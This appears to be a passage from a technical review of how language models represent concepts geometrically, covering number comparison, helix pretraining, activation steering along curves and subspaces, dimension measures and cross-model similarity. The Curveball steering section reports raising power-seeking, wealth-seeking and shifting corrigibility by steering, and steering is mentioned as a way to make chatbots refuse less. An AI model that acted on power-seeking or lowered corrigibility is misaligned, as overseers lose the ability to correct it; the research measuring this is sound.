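Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, also represents numbers along a curve, but it can compare them without using the curve. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) gave the model prompts ending in "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". They looked for the part of each number's activation that determines which number the model identifies as larger.

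At the first number, this was a single direction in layer 13. The projection onto it rises roughly in proportion to the number's logarithm. In one test, the researchers ran the model on 12 and 61 but replaced the projection for 12 with that for 99. The model then gave 12 as the maximum, so it treated the first number as larger but still copied out its actual value. On new pairs, patches along this direction changed the answer as predicted 94 per cent of the time. Patching left the rest of the activation unchanged, so the patched activation lay off the curve, yet the model handled it consistently.

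An attention head in layer 14 copies the first number's magnitude to the position of the second. There the activation contains

v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂),

where y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, v₁ and v₂ are nearly orthogonal directions, and f₁ and f₂ rise with the numbers. Every pair of numbers is then a point in a plane, and a straight line separates the pairs with a larger first number from the rest. Patching this plane had about as much effect as patching the whole residual stream at that point. When the researchers set the coordinates to values on a grid, the model's preferred answer changed across a boundary roughly parallel to that line.

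The model reaches the answer in two stages, although a single straight boundary would be enough. Six neurons in layer 14 respond to particular ranges of the two numbers, or compare them within a limited range. Six neurons in layer 15 combine these results into a comparison that works across the whole range, and write the outcome along one direction. When the researchers repeated the patch on the plane while holding these twelve neurons at their original values, it was much less effective.

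The researchers found the first number's directions with distributed alignment search, which can exploit pathways that the model doesn't normally use. At the second number, a direction learned this way partly encoded the outcome of the comparison, so they used the first principal component instead. The head and the twelve neurons make it less likely that the patches work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. But the patches show only that the linear route is enough to control the answer, and the model may also use other routes. With three numbers, the model marks at each position whether the current number is the largest so far, again using one direction for each number.

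### Order, matching and wrapping round

Finding the larger of two numbers requires only the sign of their difference, which can be computed from any direction along which the numbers increase. The last step of line breaking also compares two numbers, the space left on the line and the length of the next word. At this step, Claude's representations of the two are nearly straight and nearly orthogonal, much like Qwen's plane.

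Detecting that two numbers nearly match is harder with one direction, because the score has to rise as the numbers get closer and fall as they move apart. If the numbers lie on a curve, an attention head can do it with a single dot product. Circles help with addition because the last digit has to start again after 9, as in 8 + 6, and this happens automatically on a circle of period 10. The range of values and the precision needed also affect the geometry. Claude uses six dimensions to distinguish 150 character counts, but represents word lengths of up to about 15 with only moderate curvature.

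These differences explain the cases studied so far, but they are not strict requirements. Some of Qwen's neurons respond when two numbers on its flat plane are close together, so an MLP can detect a match without a curve. A curve at one token may also not be used in a calculation at another, as with the circle of months. Each detailed study covers only one model, and another model might solve the same task differently.

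### Training numbers onto a helix

If addition benefits from a particular arrangement, supplying it during training should help. Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026), in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, tested this by adding a term to the training loss:

loss = language-modelling loss + λ(1 − CKA).

CKA is a similarity score that equals 1 when the centred activations for the numbers have the same arrangement as the points on a chosen helix, apart from rotation and overall size. The constant λ sets the strength of the pull. The researchers applied the pull from 5 to 40 per cent of the way through training, then trained the model without it for the remaining 60 per cent.

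They trained models with 53 million parameters on 300 million tokens of web text, 2 per cent of it addition problems. The helix term raised accuracy on unseen problems, averaged over the whole of training, from 18.4 to 69.9 per cent. This average reflects how early a model learns as well as how well it finally performs. Without the term, none of eight runs reached 90 per cent accuracy, but all eight did with four times as much training, and the gain in average accuracy from the term shrank to 16.5 points. A helix with the numbers in shuffled order gave no gain, so the extra loss term alone does not explain the improvement.

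A loss term whose target has one circle for each digit worked nearly as well as one whose target is the helix. The tokenizer gives each number up to 999 a single token, so the input doesn't show that 47 consists of four tens and seven units. The helix supplies this structure. With a separate token for each digit, models learned about as quickly as with the best such loss term, and adding the helix then helped little.

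When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned partly trained versions of the open model OLMo-2-7B on three operations at once, the helix raised accuracy on addition and subtraction by 12 to 21 points but lowered it on multiplication by 11 to 12. Adding a fixed number moves every point on the helix by the same rotation and shift, but multiplying by one does not. Kantamneni and Tegmark had found a helix for the sum in trained models, at the token that predicts the answer, but applying the helix there also made small models worse at addition.

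The experiment shows that a suitable arrangement can speed up learning and that a model given one can learn to use it, but not that ordinary models learn addition by forming a helix first. In OLMo-2-7B, the arrangements for numbers, months and hours reached half their final strength by 21 billion training tokens, but the ability to count steps through them appeared only after 84 or 630 billion. In another test, on OLMo-2 models without the added term, moving activations onto a perfect helix never improved the answers, but giving a number the helix coordinates of a different number made accuracy collapse wherever the model could add. Ordinary models therefore read numbers from these directions.

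## Steering models along lines, subspaces and curves

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs to change its output in a chosen way. Developers mostly want it for control, for example to make a chatbot more cheerful or less likely to refuse requests. It can also test a geometric description. If the weekdays lie on a curve that the model uses, moving an activation along the curve should change the day in the answer and little else. A path that leaves the curve should do this less well.

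### Three ways to move an activation

The simplest method adds a fixed vector v to the activation h:

h′ = h + αv.

The vector is usually a difference in means, and α sets the strength. The formula doesn't limit α, so a large value can move the activation far from any that the model normally produces.

Straight-line interpolation fixes both ends. If h₀ is the average activation for Monday and h₁ the average for Thursday, the path is

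π(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + th₁,

where t runs from 0 to 1. To follow a fitted curve instead, the researcher interpolates the position along the curve. If s(u) is the point on the curve at position u, the path is

π(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁).

The curved path from Monday (position 0) to Thursday (position 3) reaches Tuesday's average activation at t = 1/3 and Wednesday's at t = 2/3.

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a flat unit circle, and a later layer scores each day by the dot product of the activation with that day's position. Halfway along the arc from Monday to Thursday, Tuesday and Wednesday each score 0.90, and Monday and Thursday each score 0.22. The midpoint of the straight line is only 0.22 from the centre, so the scores there shrink to 0.20 and 0.05. Steering along the straight line should therefore make the model much less certain, but the highest-scoring day would still change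 from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday.

### From one weekday to another

Wurgaft and colleagues compared straight and curved paths at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, using the splines they had fitted through the average activations for weekdays, months, letters and ages. They placed 50 points along each path. They then substituted each point for the activation at the last token of 16 prompts, such as "What day is four days after Monday?", and recorded the probabilities of the possible answers.

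Probability moved steadily from each value to the next along the curved paths, but jumped between values that are not neighbours along the straight ones. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* describes how, in the middle of some straight paths between weekdays, the model favoured tokens that were not days. The jumps mean that the averages do not form a flat circle with a simple read-out like the one above.

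To measure how natural the outputs were, the researchers compared them with a curve fitted to the model's ordinary answers. For weekdays, each answer is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. Taking the square root of every entry turns the list into a point on a unit sphere, because the probabilities add up to 1. The researchers averaged the lists for each correct answer and drew a spline through the resulting points. Distances along this curve closely matched distances along the activation curve.

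The score of a steered output p is its distance, −ln Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), from the nearest point q on the output curve. An output on the curve scores 0. An output split evenly between Monday and Thursday scores 0.35 if the nearest point on the curve gives Monday a probability of 1. The table gives the total score over a whole path, averaged over pairs of values.

| Concept | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
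| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The score penalises blurred or irrelevant answers but not skipped values. A path would score 0 if the model's answer jumped from a confident Monday to a confident Thursday in one step, or if it stayed at a confident Monday throughout. The score does not measure the order of the answers, which is separate evidence.

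The researchers also worked backwards, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. The resulting activations followed the activation curve with an R² of 0.75 to 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters, but only 0.47 for ages. Straight lines scored 0.23 to 0.42. The match is useful evidence because the search was not given the activation curve. However, the search could change only the first 32 principal components of the model's ordinary activations, so it had little chance of finding a very different route to the same outputs.

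In another test, the prompt placed unrelated words on a 5 × 5 grid, and the researchers fitted a surface to the words' activations. Moving along one coordinate of the surface changed the predicted row but kept the column, and moving along the other changed the column but kept the row. Straight paths again caused jumps. In a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley, a straight path between two positions produced a blurred car, whereas a curved path moved the car smoothly up the hill. These blurred frames are better evidence than the correlation of 0.99 that the researchers report between the two curves in the car network. The researchers calculated the network's "output" probabilities from the activation's distances to the average activations, which largely guarantees a match.

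In all the language tasks, the answer is the concept itself, and layer 28 is near the end of a 32-layer model. The results therefore concern how late activations determine the next token, and they give little evidence about how the model computed the day. Wurgaft and colleagues have not yet tested concepts such as refusal or flattery, which show up over whole replies.

### Curvature or known stopping points

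Apart from its curvature, the curved path has the advantage of passing through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, which the researchers computed from prompts with those answers. Putting the average activation for Wednesday into the model should produce roughly the average answer for Wednesday, which lies on the output curve by construction. When the concept is age, the spline passes through 91 such averages, so nearly every point on a long path is close to one.

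The advantage would exist even if the days formed no curve. If each day had its own direction at right angles to the others, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would score equally on those two days and 0 on the rest, so the answer would jump from Monday to Thursday. A spline drawn through the same seven points in calendar order would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday on the way. The researchers did get the order of weekdays and months from the activations, by sorting the averages by their angle in the first two principal components, but they supplied the order of letters and ages themselves.

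Wurgaft and colleagues did not include a control that steers along short straight segments through the same averages. With the seven days evenly spaced on a flat circle of radius 1, these segments would never be more than 0.10 from the circle, compared with 0.78 for the direct line from Monday to Thursday. If the segments steered as well as the spline, the gain would come from passing through the averages, and smooth curvature would add nothing.

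Their comparison is also uneven because they replaced the whole activation on the straight paths but changed only its 64 leading principal components on the curved ones. Some of the damage on the straight paths could come from overwriting the remaining components.

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) removed this second difference in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*. They repeated the four tasks in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, changing only the 64 components for both the straight line and the spline. The two methods then got almost equal results on the same kind of naturalness score. Both scored 0.101 for weekdays, while the straight line did slightly better on months and ages, and the spline on letters.

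This does not prove that the original gain came from the uneven comparison, because neither path steered well here. At the end of the path for weekdays, the target day had an average probability of only 0.049 and was the most likely token in 29 per cent of cases. Wurgaft and colleagues had obtained clear transitions by changing the same number of components in the base model. This discrepancy is unexplained, so it is still unclear how much of the benefit depends on the shape of the path.

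### Learning a path from the outputs

Oozeer and colleagues wanted a method that needs neither labelled averages nor a known order. They trained a small network, an encoder, to turn each activation into a short list of numbers, so that the distance between two lists would match the distance between the model's output probabilities for the two activations. A step in activation space then counts as longer the more it changes the output probabilities. Their path between two activations is the shortest one by this measure.

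The researcher still has to name the possible answers, such as the seven weekday tokens, but does not have to label the prompts. The table compares this learned path with the two standard ones. Lower distances from the output curve are better.

| Concept | Distance, straight | Distance, spline | Distance, learned | Target probability, straight or spline | Target probability, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
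| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

The learned path was much more natural for weekdays and months, but less natural than a straight line for letters and ages. Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the standard paths look natural on the larger tasks because they mostly fail to steer. That explanation does not fit ages well, because the spline passed through 95 per cent of the intermediate ages and always ended with the target as the most likely token. The learned path passed through 14 per cent of the intermediate ages.

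The higher target probabilities are not evidence for the learned geometry either. All the paths end at the same average activation, and the methods differ there only in how much of it they insert. The learned method replaces all 4,096 numbers, while the other two replace only the 64 components. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge this difference and list straight and spline paths through the whole activation space as a control for future work.

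For weekdays, they also calculated the exact effect of each small step on the output by differentiating through the rest of the model. This path differed from the encoder's by an average of 0.2 per cent of the distance between its ends, so the encoder is a good substitute for the slower calculation in this case. But two paths that both stayed close to the straight line would agree just as well, so the agreement does not show that a curved path was necessary.

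### Covering a whole concept

Moving between two known values tests only part of a description of a concept. A good description of "animals" should contain every animal and nothing else. Appapogu and colleagues built their benchmark, MAXBENCH (September 2026), around these two requirements, which they call completeness and exclusivity. They compared ten methods on six concepts (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years) in four language models.

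Each method receives activations from sentences such as "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is", taken just before the missing word, and returns a region of activation space. The researchers draw 30 random points from the region. For each point s, they give the model an ordinary instruction that does not mention the concept, and move its activations part of the way towards the point:

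h′ = (1 − α)h + αs.

They reduce α as the reply goes on, so that the model can finish its text normally.

Another language model then scores each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it clearly expresses the concept, is fluent and follows the instruction. The concept score measures exclusivity, and a fourth score, diversity, measures completeness. Diversity is the sum of two entropies, each scaled to run from 0 to 1: that of the individual items mentioned, such as lions and sparrows, and that of their categories, such as mammals and birds. Entropy is high when the mentions are spread evenly and zero when they are all the same. The final score is the harmonic mean of the four, which a single low score pulls down sharply. For example, three scores of 2 and one of 0.5 have a harmonic mean of 1.14, compared with an ordinary average of 1.63.

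The table shows the final scores, averaged over the concepts, for one method of each main kind, with prompting and random scatter for comparison.

| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single direction (difference in means) | 1.04 | 0.74 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| Sparse autoencoder atoms | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| One region of a factor-analyser mixture | 1.40 | 1.30 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
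| Flat subspace (pairwise differences in means) | 1.59 | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.45 |
| Random scatter around the concept's average | 1.39 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.75 |

Flat subspaces were the best steering method in three models, and the factor-analyser region was slightly better in Qwen. The five ways of finding a flat subspace scored within about 0.1 of one another in every model, and using anywhere from 1 to 16 dimensions generally made little difference. Both results fit the earlier finding that much of the benefit comes from the subspace's offset, which is the concept's average activation.

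The offset also complicates the comparison between subspaces and single directions, because the single directions and the autoencoder atoms had none. For a single direction, the researchers drew points symmetrically around the origin, so about half lay on the side away from the concept. They report that adding the direction to the activation, the more usual method, made the model repeat a few items. Still, part of the gap comes from where the sampling was centred rather than from how many dimensions the concept has.

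Random scatter keeps the offset but ignores the subspace's directions. Its poor scores in the three larger models may not mean that the offset alone is insufficient there, because the scatter could have hidden a benefit from the offset. A small random change in each of thousands of dimensions adds up to a large displacement. In Qwen, random scatter scored only 0.27 out of 2 for fluency, so the scattered points mostly produced broken text.

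The subspaces captured more than the examples used to find them. In Gemma-3-1B, replies steered with the subspace from factor analysis mentioned, on average, 72 animals that were not in the data used to find it. However, across all the replies, those with higher marks for expressing the concept tended to get lower marks for following the instruction, so steering changed more than the concept.

Prompting means instructing the model to include the concept in its answer. On average, it beat every steering method in the three larger models. It failed only in Gemma-3-1B, which often did not follow the instruction. These results give developers who can edit the prompt little reason to steer with any of the geometries.

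### The spline on unseen days

A spline needs values in a known order, so Appapogu and colleagues tested it only on days of the week. In the three larger models, the scores were:

| Method | Qwen-3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spline through all seven days | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.93 |
| Spline with some days left out | 1.64 | 1.69 | 1.84 |
| Best flat subspace | 1.72 | 1.81 | 1.84 |
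| Prompting | 1.80 | 1.86 | 1.87 |

The full spline scored highest in Gemma, above even prompting. In Qwen it beat the best flat subspace by less than the variation between runs, and in Llama it scored below all five flat subspaces.

The flat methods were missing some days from their data, so the second row is the fairer comparison. With days missing from its data too, the spline only tied the best flat subspace in Gemma and did worse than all of them in Llama and Qwen. If the curve captured how the model arranges the week, it should pass close to a missing day and lose little. The losses were modest, at 0.02 to 0.09, but large enough to remove the spline's advantage. This supports the suspicion that much of the spline's benefit comes from passing through known averages.

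In the experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues, curved steering succeeded most clearly at making the days appear in order, which the benchmark does not require. A flat subspace may be enough to make a model mention every day, while a curve is still better for moving from one day to the next.

### Curveball steering

Personality traits and attitudes have no calendar to supply an order. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, handle them with kernel PCA, which runs PCA after expanding each activation into many combinations of its coordinates. With a polynomial kernel,

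k(x, y) = (x·y + γ)ᵖ,

where p is 2 or 3, the method never has to write out the expansion, because k gives the dot product of two expanded activations directly. For two coordinates and p = 2, the expansion includes x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂. A unit circle then satisfies x₁² + x₂² = 1, which is a flat condition in the expanded space.

The researchers project examples with and without a trait onto the leading kernel components and compute the difference between the two groups' average positions. To steer, they project the current activation onto the same components, move it a fixed distance along that difference, and find an ordinary activation that approximately matches the new position. They then add back the part of the original activation that the components did not capture. A straight step in the kernel's expanded space usually becomes a curved path in the original activation space, and the path's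 length and direction depend on the starting point.

On artificial data from patches of a sphere in 512 dimensions, Curveball steering had a large advantage when the surface curved strongly, but little when it was nearly flat. The results on two small language models were mixed. For the first four traits, the table gives the increase in the probability of choosing an answer that shows the trait, in percentage points. For the others, it gives the increase in a score out of 100 assigned by another language model.

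| Trait | Llama-3.2-1B, Curveball | Llama-3.2-1B, linear | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
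| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball did better in ten of the sixteen comparisons, linear steering did better in five, and they tied in one. In Llama, each method won four, and linear steering made the model far ruder. In Phi, linear steering hardly affected the four multiple-choice traits, so it was an easy baseline to beat. The scores measure only the trait, so a method could score well while damaging the rest of the reply.

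Raval and colleagues attribute the gains to curvature, but their measurement of curvature is weak. They trained autoencoders to compress the activations, then compared the distance between pairs of points along the learned surface in activation space with the straight-line distance in the compressed coordinates. They treat any ratio of these distances far from 1 as a sign that the space is not flat. But a perfectly flat region also gives a ratio of 3 everywhere if the autoencoder shrinks it to a third of its size.

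Their other analysis suggests a simpler explanation. When they clustered the activations for corrigibility, the best steering direction varied considerably between clusters. Curveball adapts to this variation, while linear steering uses one compromise direction for every activation. A method that chose among several straight directions could adapt too, so comparing it with Curveball would show whether the bending itself helps.

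### Keeping close to ordinary activations

Curved paths, stopping points and offsets all keep a steered activation near those the model produces by itself. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) suggests why this may matter. It describes ordinary activations as sitting in basins, with the model's later layers partly correcting small disturbances. On this account, good steering moves an activation from one basin to another. A method that used the basins to set the size of the change did better than steering with a fixed strength when switching a model between English and Chinese.

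A straight path can also change an activation's length, as it did on the circle. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) separates changes in length from changes in direction. Across seven models and four sets of concepts, probes worked almost as well on activations scaled to the same length, while probes that received only the length performed near chance. The direction therefore carries most of the information about these concepts. The paper still advises against always keeping the length fixed, and treats length as a second setting to control.

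The shape of the path should matter more when the straight line strays further from observed activations. *PersonaManifold* (2026) steers models between personas. The straight and curved paths nearly coincided for some pairs of personas, but for others the straight path crossed regions with no observed personas and the model's behaviour became incoherent. The ratio of the distance along the curve to the straight-line distance indicated beforehand which pairs would benefit from a curved path.

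## Dimension and similarity of whole representations

Several measures do not require concept labels, unlike probes and fitted curves. They take all the activations a model produces for a large sample of inputs and measure either how many dimensions those activations occupy or how closely their arrangement matches that of another set. Researchers can use them to follow a model through training without choosing concepts in advance, and to compare models whose activation spaces have different axes and numbers of dimensions, as in the comparison of how prompts move word representations.

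### Dimension measured by variance

The participation ratio combines the variances of the cloud's principal components, which are the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of its covariance matrix, into one number:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is D. For eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1, it is 6²/(16 + 1 + 1) = 36/18 = 2. The cloud extends in three directions, but the ratio is below 3 because the variance is much larger in one of them. The ratio does not determine the cloud's shape, since points on a circle and points filling a disc both score 2.

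A small sample makes the measured ratio too low. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that if every neuron is recorded, 1 divided by the measured ratio is roughly 1 divided by the true ratio, plus 1/P, where P is the number of inputs. A cloud with a true ratio of 100 would have a measured ratio of about 67 with 200 inputs and 95 with 2,000. The paper's corrected estimator removes most of this bias by averaging only over products that involve different inputs.

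Noise has the opposite effect. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a token's average activation over a limited number of contexts has some error in every dimension. If the cloud with eigenvalues 4, 1 and 1 lay in a space of 4,096 dimensions, an error variance of 0.01 in each would raise its ratio from 2 to 119. Computing the averages separately from two halves of the contexts and using the covariance between the halves corrects for this, because independent errors cancel on average.

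### Dimension measured by neighbours

The months in the invented word-count table have a participation ratio of 6.2, although their loop has an intrinsic dimension of 1. In *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) estimate intrinsic dimension using only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours.

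Let μ be the distance to the second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to the nearest. If the points are evenly spread nearby, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches out to the second. The volume of a ball in d dimensions grows with the dth power of its radius, so the share of points with a ratio above μ should be μ⁻ᵈ. Taking logarithms gives

d = −ln(share of points with a ratio above μ) / ln μ.

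Half the points should have a ratio above 2 on a line, above 1.41 on a plane and above 1.07 in ten dimensions. Facco and colleagues discarded the largest tenth of the ratios and fitted the formula to the rest. On 2,500 points from a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, the estimated dimension was 2.01.

The estimated dimension depends on the scale. When they added slight noise to a plane in 20 other directions, the estimate was 2 with about 1,000 points but rose as they added more points, because the nearest neighbours were then so close that noise dominated the distances. They therefore repeat the estimate at many sample sizes and look for a range where it stays constant. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) also uses more distant neighbours, which makes the estimate less sensitive to noise.

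The method needs many scattered points, so it cannot replace fitting a curve to a handful of centroids. If the centroids for the seven weekdays are evenly spaced around a circle, each has two equally close neighbours, so every ratio of second-neighbour to first-neighbour distance is 1 and the formula gives no finite dimension.

### How many clouds a linear read-out can separate

Manifold capacity, which SueYeon Chung and others developed in 2018, connects dimension to the information a later layer can extract. Suppose the activations for each concept form a cloud, and there are P such clouds in N dimensions, each with a random yes-or-no label. The capacity is the largest ratio P/N at which a flat boundary can usually separate the yes clouds from the no clouds.

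If every cloud is a single point, the capacity is 2. If each cloud stretches without limit in D directions of its own, the read-out has to be orthogonal to all of them. That uses up PD dimensions and leaves N − PD in which to separate P points, so P = 2(N − PD) and the capacity P/N is 2/(1 + 2D). In 4,096 dimensions, a linear read-out could separate about 8,192 points but only 390 clouds that each stretch in ten directions. Clouds of limited size have capacities between these two values.

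Chun and colleagues cite earlier findings that dimension tends to fall from stage to stage in image networks and the visual cortex, which makes categories easier to separate. Unlike the participation ratio, capacity requires labels showing which activations belong to the same concept. It covers random divisions of the concepts into two groups, rather than the single division to which a probe's accuracy applies.

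### Across layers and through training

Researchers have found that intrinsic dimension rises over the early layers and then falls in image networks and some large transformers. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) found a distinct stretch of layers with high intrinsic dimension in five language models. Activations in these layers were the first to transfer well to other language tasks, and one model's activations there could predict another's. Models in which this stretch began earlier were better at predicting text. Even high intrinsic dimensions are small compared with the number of coordinates. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) estimated them at only 1 to 3 per cent of that number in six models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

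Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed the OLMo and Pythia families through training, using saved copies of each model. They measured the final layer's activations at the last token of ordinary web text. Their main measure, RankMe, is another way of counting dimensions by variance:

RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

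where pᵢ is the share of the variance along component i. For eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1, it is 2.38. The prediction loss fell almost steadily, but RankMe went down, up and down again.

| Phase | Change in the activations | What accompanied it |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | Rapid collapse onto a few directions | Repetitive output unrelated to the context |
| Entropy-seeking | RankMe grew two- to threefold | Closer match to short word sequences in the training text |
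| Compression-seeking | Variance became concentrated in the leading directions | Most of the improvement on factual questions |

Li and colleagues measured how closely the model's predictions agreed with the training text. They found the longest sequence in that text that matched the end of the current context, usually five tokens or fewer, and compared the model's predictions with what followed it. In the Pythia models, this agreement peaked late in the second phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, then rose sharply, while accuracy on multiple-choice science questions improved in both later phases.

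A small linear model reproduced the sequence of phases when some tokens were much more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than tokens. It first separated the common tokens, then expanded its representations, and finally fitted the rare tokens into directions it already used. This final compression disappeared when all tokens were equally common or the model had enough dimensions. This gives a plausible cause for the phases, but Li and colleagues describe the links between the phases and abilities as mainly correlational.

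They also studied a version of Llama 3.1 8B during later training. RankMe rose while the model learned from example answers and from human preferences, and fell during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. After reinforcement learning, the model solved more mathematics problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each but fewer when it had 256, so the fall in dimension accompanied a narrower range of solutions.

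### Comparing two clouds

Two models' representations can have the same dimension but arrange inputs differently. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares these arrangements. The researcher runs the same inputs through both models, computes the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs within each model, and correlates the two lists of distances, usually by rank.

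Centred kernel alignment (CKA), the score that Hong and colleagues used to pull numbers onto a helix, works from covariances instead. Simon Kornblith and others introduced it for neural networks in 2019. Its linear version is

CKA = ‖Cov(X, Y)‖² / (‖Cov(X)‖ ‖Cov(Y)‖),

where X and Y are the two models' activations, Cov(X, Y) holds the covariance of every coordinate of X with every coordinate of Y, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It ranges from 0 to 1. Like CKA, RSA ignores rotation and overall size.

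Suppose the first network places four inputs at A = (3, 0), B = (−3, 0), C = (0, 1) and D = (0, −1), and the second places them at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1).

| Pair of inputs | Distance in the first network | Distance in the second network |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 2 |
| C and D | 2 | 2 |
| Each of the other four pairs | 3.16 | 1.41 |

The variances of the two coordinates are 4.5 and 0.5 in the first network and 0.5 and 0.5 in the second. The covariances between matching coordinates are 1.5 and 0.5, and all other covariances are 0. CKA is therefore (1.5² + 0.5²) / (√(4.5² + 0.5²) × √(0.5² + 0.5²)) = 2.5/3.20 = 0.78. The rank correlation between the distances is 0. If RSA used cosine distances instead, the correlation would be 1, because the angles between the inputs are the same in both networks. So a similarity score is hard to interpret unless the researcher states which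 relations it compares.

### The claim that models converge

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and others proposed that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of the world, whatever kind of data they learn from. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. To test it, they ran 1,024 Wikipedia images through vision models and the captions through language models. For each image-caption pair, they found the image's ten nearest neighbours among the images and the caption's ten nearest among the captions, then calculated the share of pairs that appeared in both lists. The overlap was greater for better language models, but CKA showed only a weak trend.

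Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. With n inputs and two sets of independent random vectors in d dimensions, linear CKA is about d/(n + d), which is 0.8 for 1,024 inputs and 4,096 dimensions. Real activations vary less evenly, so their chance level is lower, but it still grows with the model's width. Deeper models also have more chances of a high score, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. The chance level for neighbour overlap is only about 0.01 in this example and does not depend on width.

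Their correction shuffles the captions among the images many times and repeats the whole procedure, including the search over layers. It then sets the zero point at a score τ that shuffled data exceed only 5 per cent of the time:

corrected score = (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if this is negative.

When τ = 0.80, the correction reduces a raw score of 0.85 to 0.25. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry.

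With only 1,024 images, however, the nearest neighbours are not very close. If the collection contains few cars, both models may match one car with another because there are no closer matches. In a larger collection, a car's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose in the vision model, but a caption naming the same make in the language model. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection was enlarged to 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62, so the larger collection alone does not explain the fall. The overlap between images and text stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, at 1 per cent of its size. The models' representations are therefore similar for broad categories but much less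 similar for finer distinctions.

Koepke and colleagues also tested newer language models, and those that did better on reasoning benchmarks did not continue the earlier rise in overlap with a fixed vision model. Longer captions increased overlap only up to about 100 to 250 words. On images of everyday objects and animals, similarity between vision and language models was 83 to 92 per cent of the similarity between vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent when measured by RSA. CKA gives more weight to the few directions with the most variance, and these mostly separate broad categories.

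In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion that only local structure converges. Neighbour overlap compares which inputs are related, whereas CKA compares numerical relations, so the two measures differ in more than whether they are local or global. They connected all the inputs in each model using the set of links with the smallest total length, then counted the links the two models shared. This global measure also rose with capability after the chance correction. The rise flattened when they required the lengths of shared links, or the distances between shared neighbours, to agree closely. But they used the same 1,024 pairs, so their result may also reflect only broad categories.

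Sparse features are one proposed explanation for this agreement. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) suggest that different models assign similar sets of attributes to an object but give them different weights and directions. Objects that share many attributes would then be neighbours in every model, though the exact distances would differ. As evidence, they report that sparse autoencoder features often matched better across models than the activations they came from.

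Measurement noise can also reduce a score. A caption mentions only part of an image, and language models differ in how much their activations change between captions of the same scene. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, used several captions per scene to estimate what CKA would be without this variation. With single captions, a 22-million-parameter sentence encoder matched a vision model better than any of the 7-billion-parameter language models did. After the correction, the encoder fell behind the Pythia family on a set of video clips. A ranking based on single captions may therefore partly reflect how sensitive each model is to wording.

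### Large variance and importance

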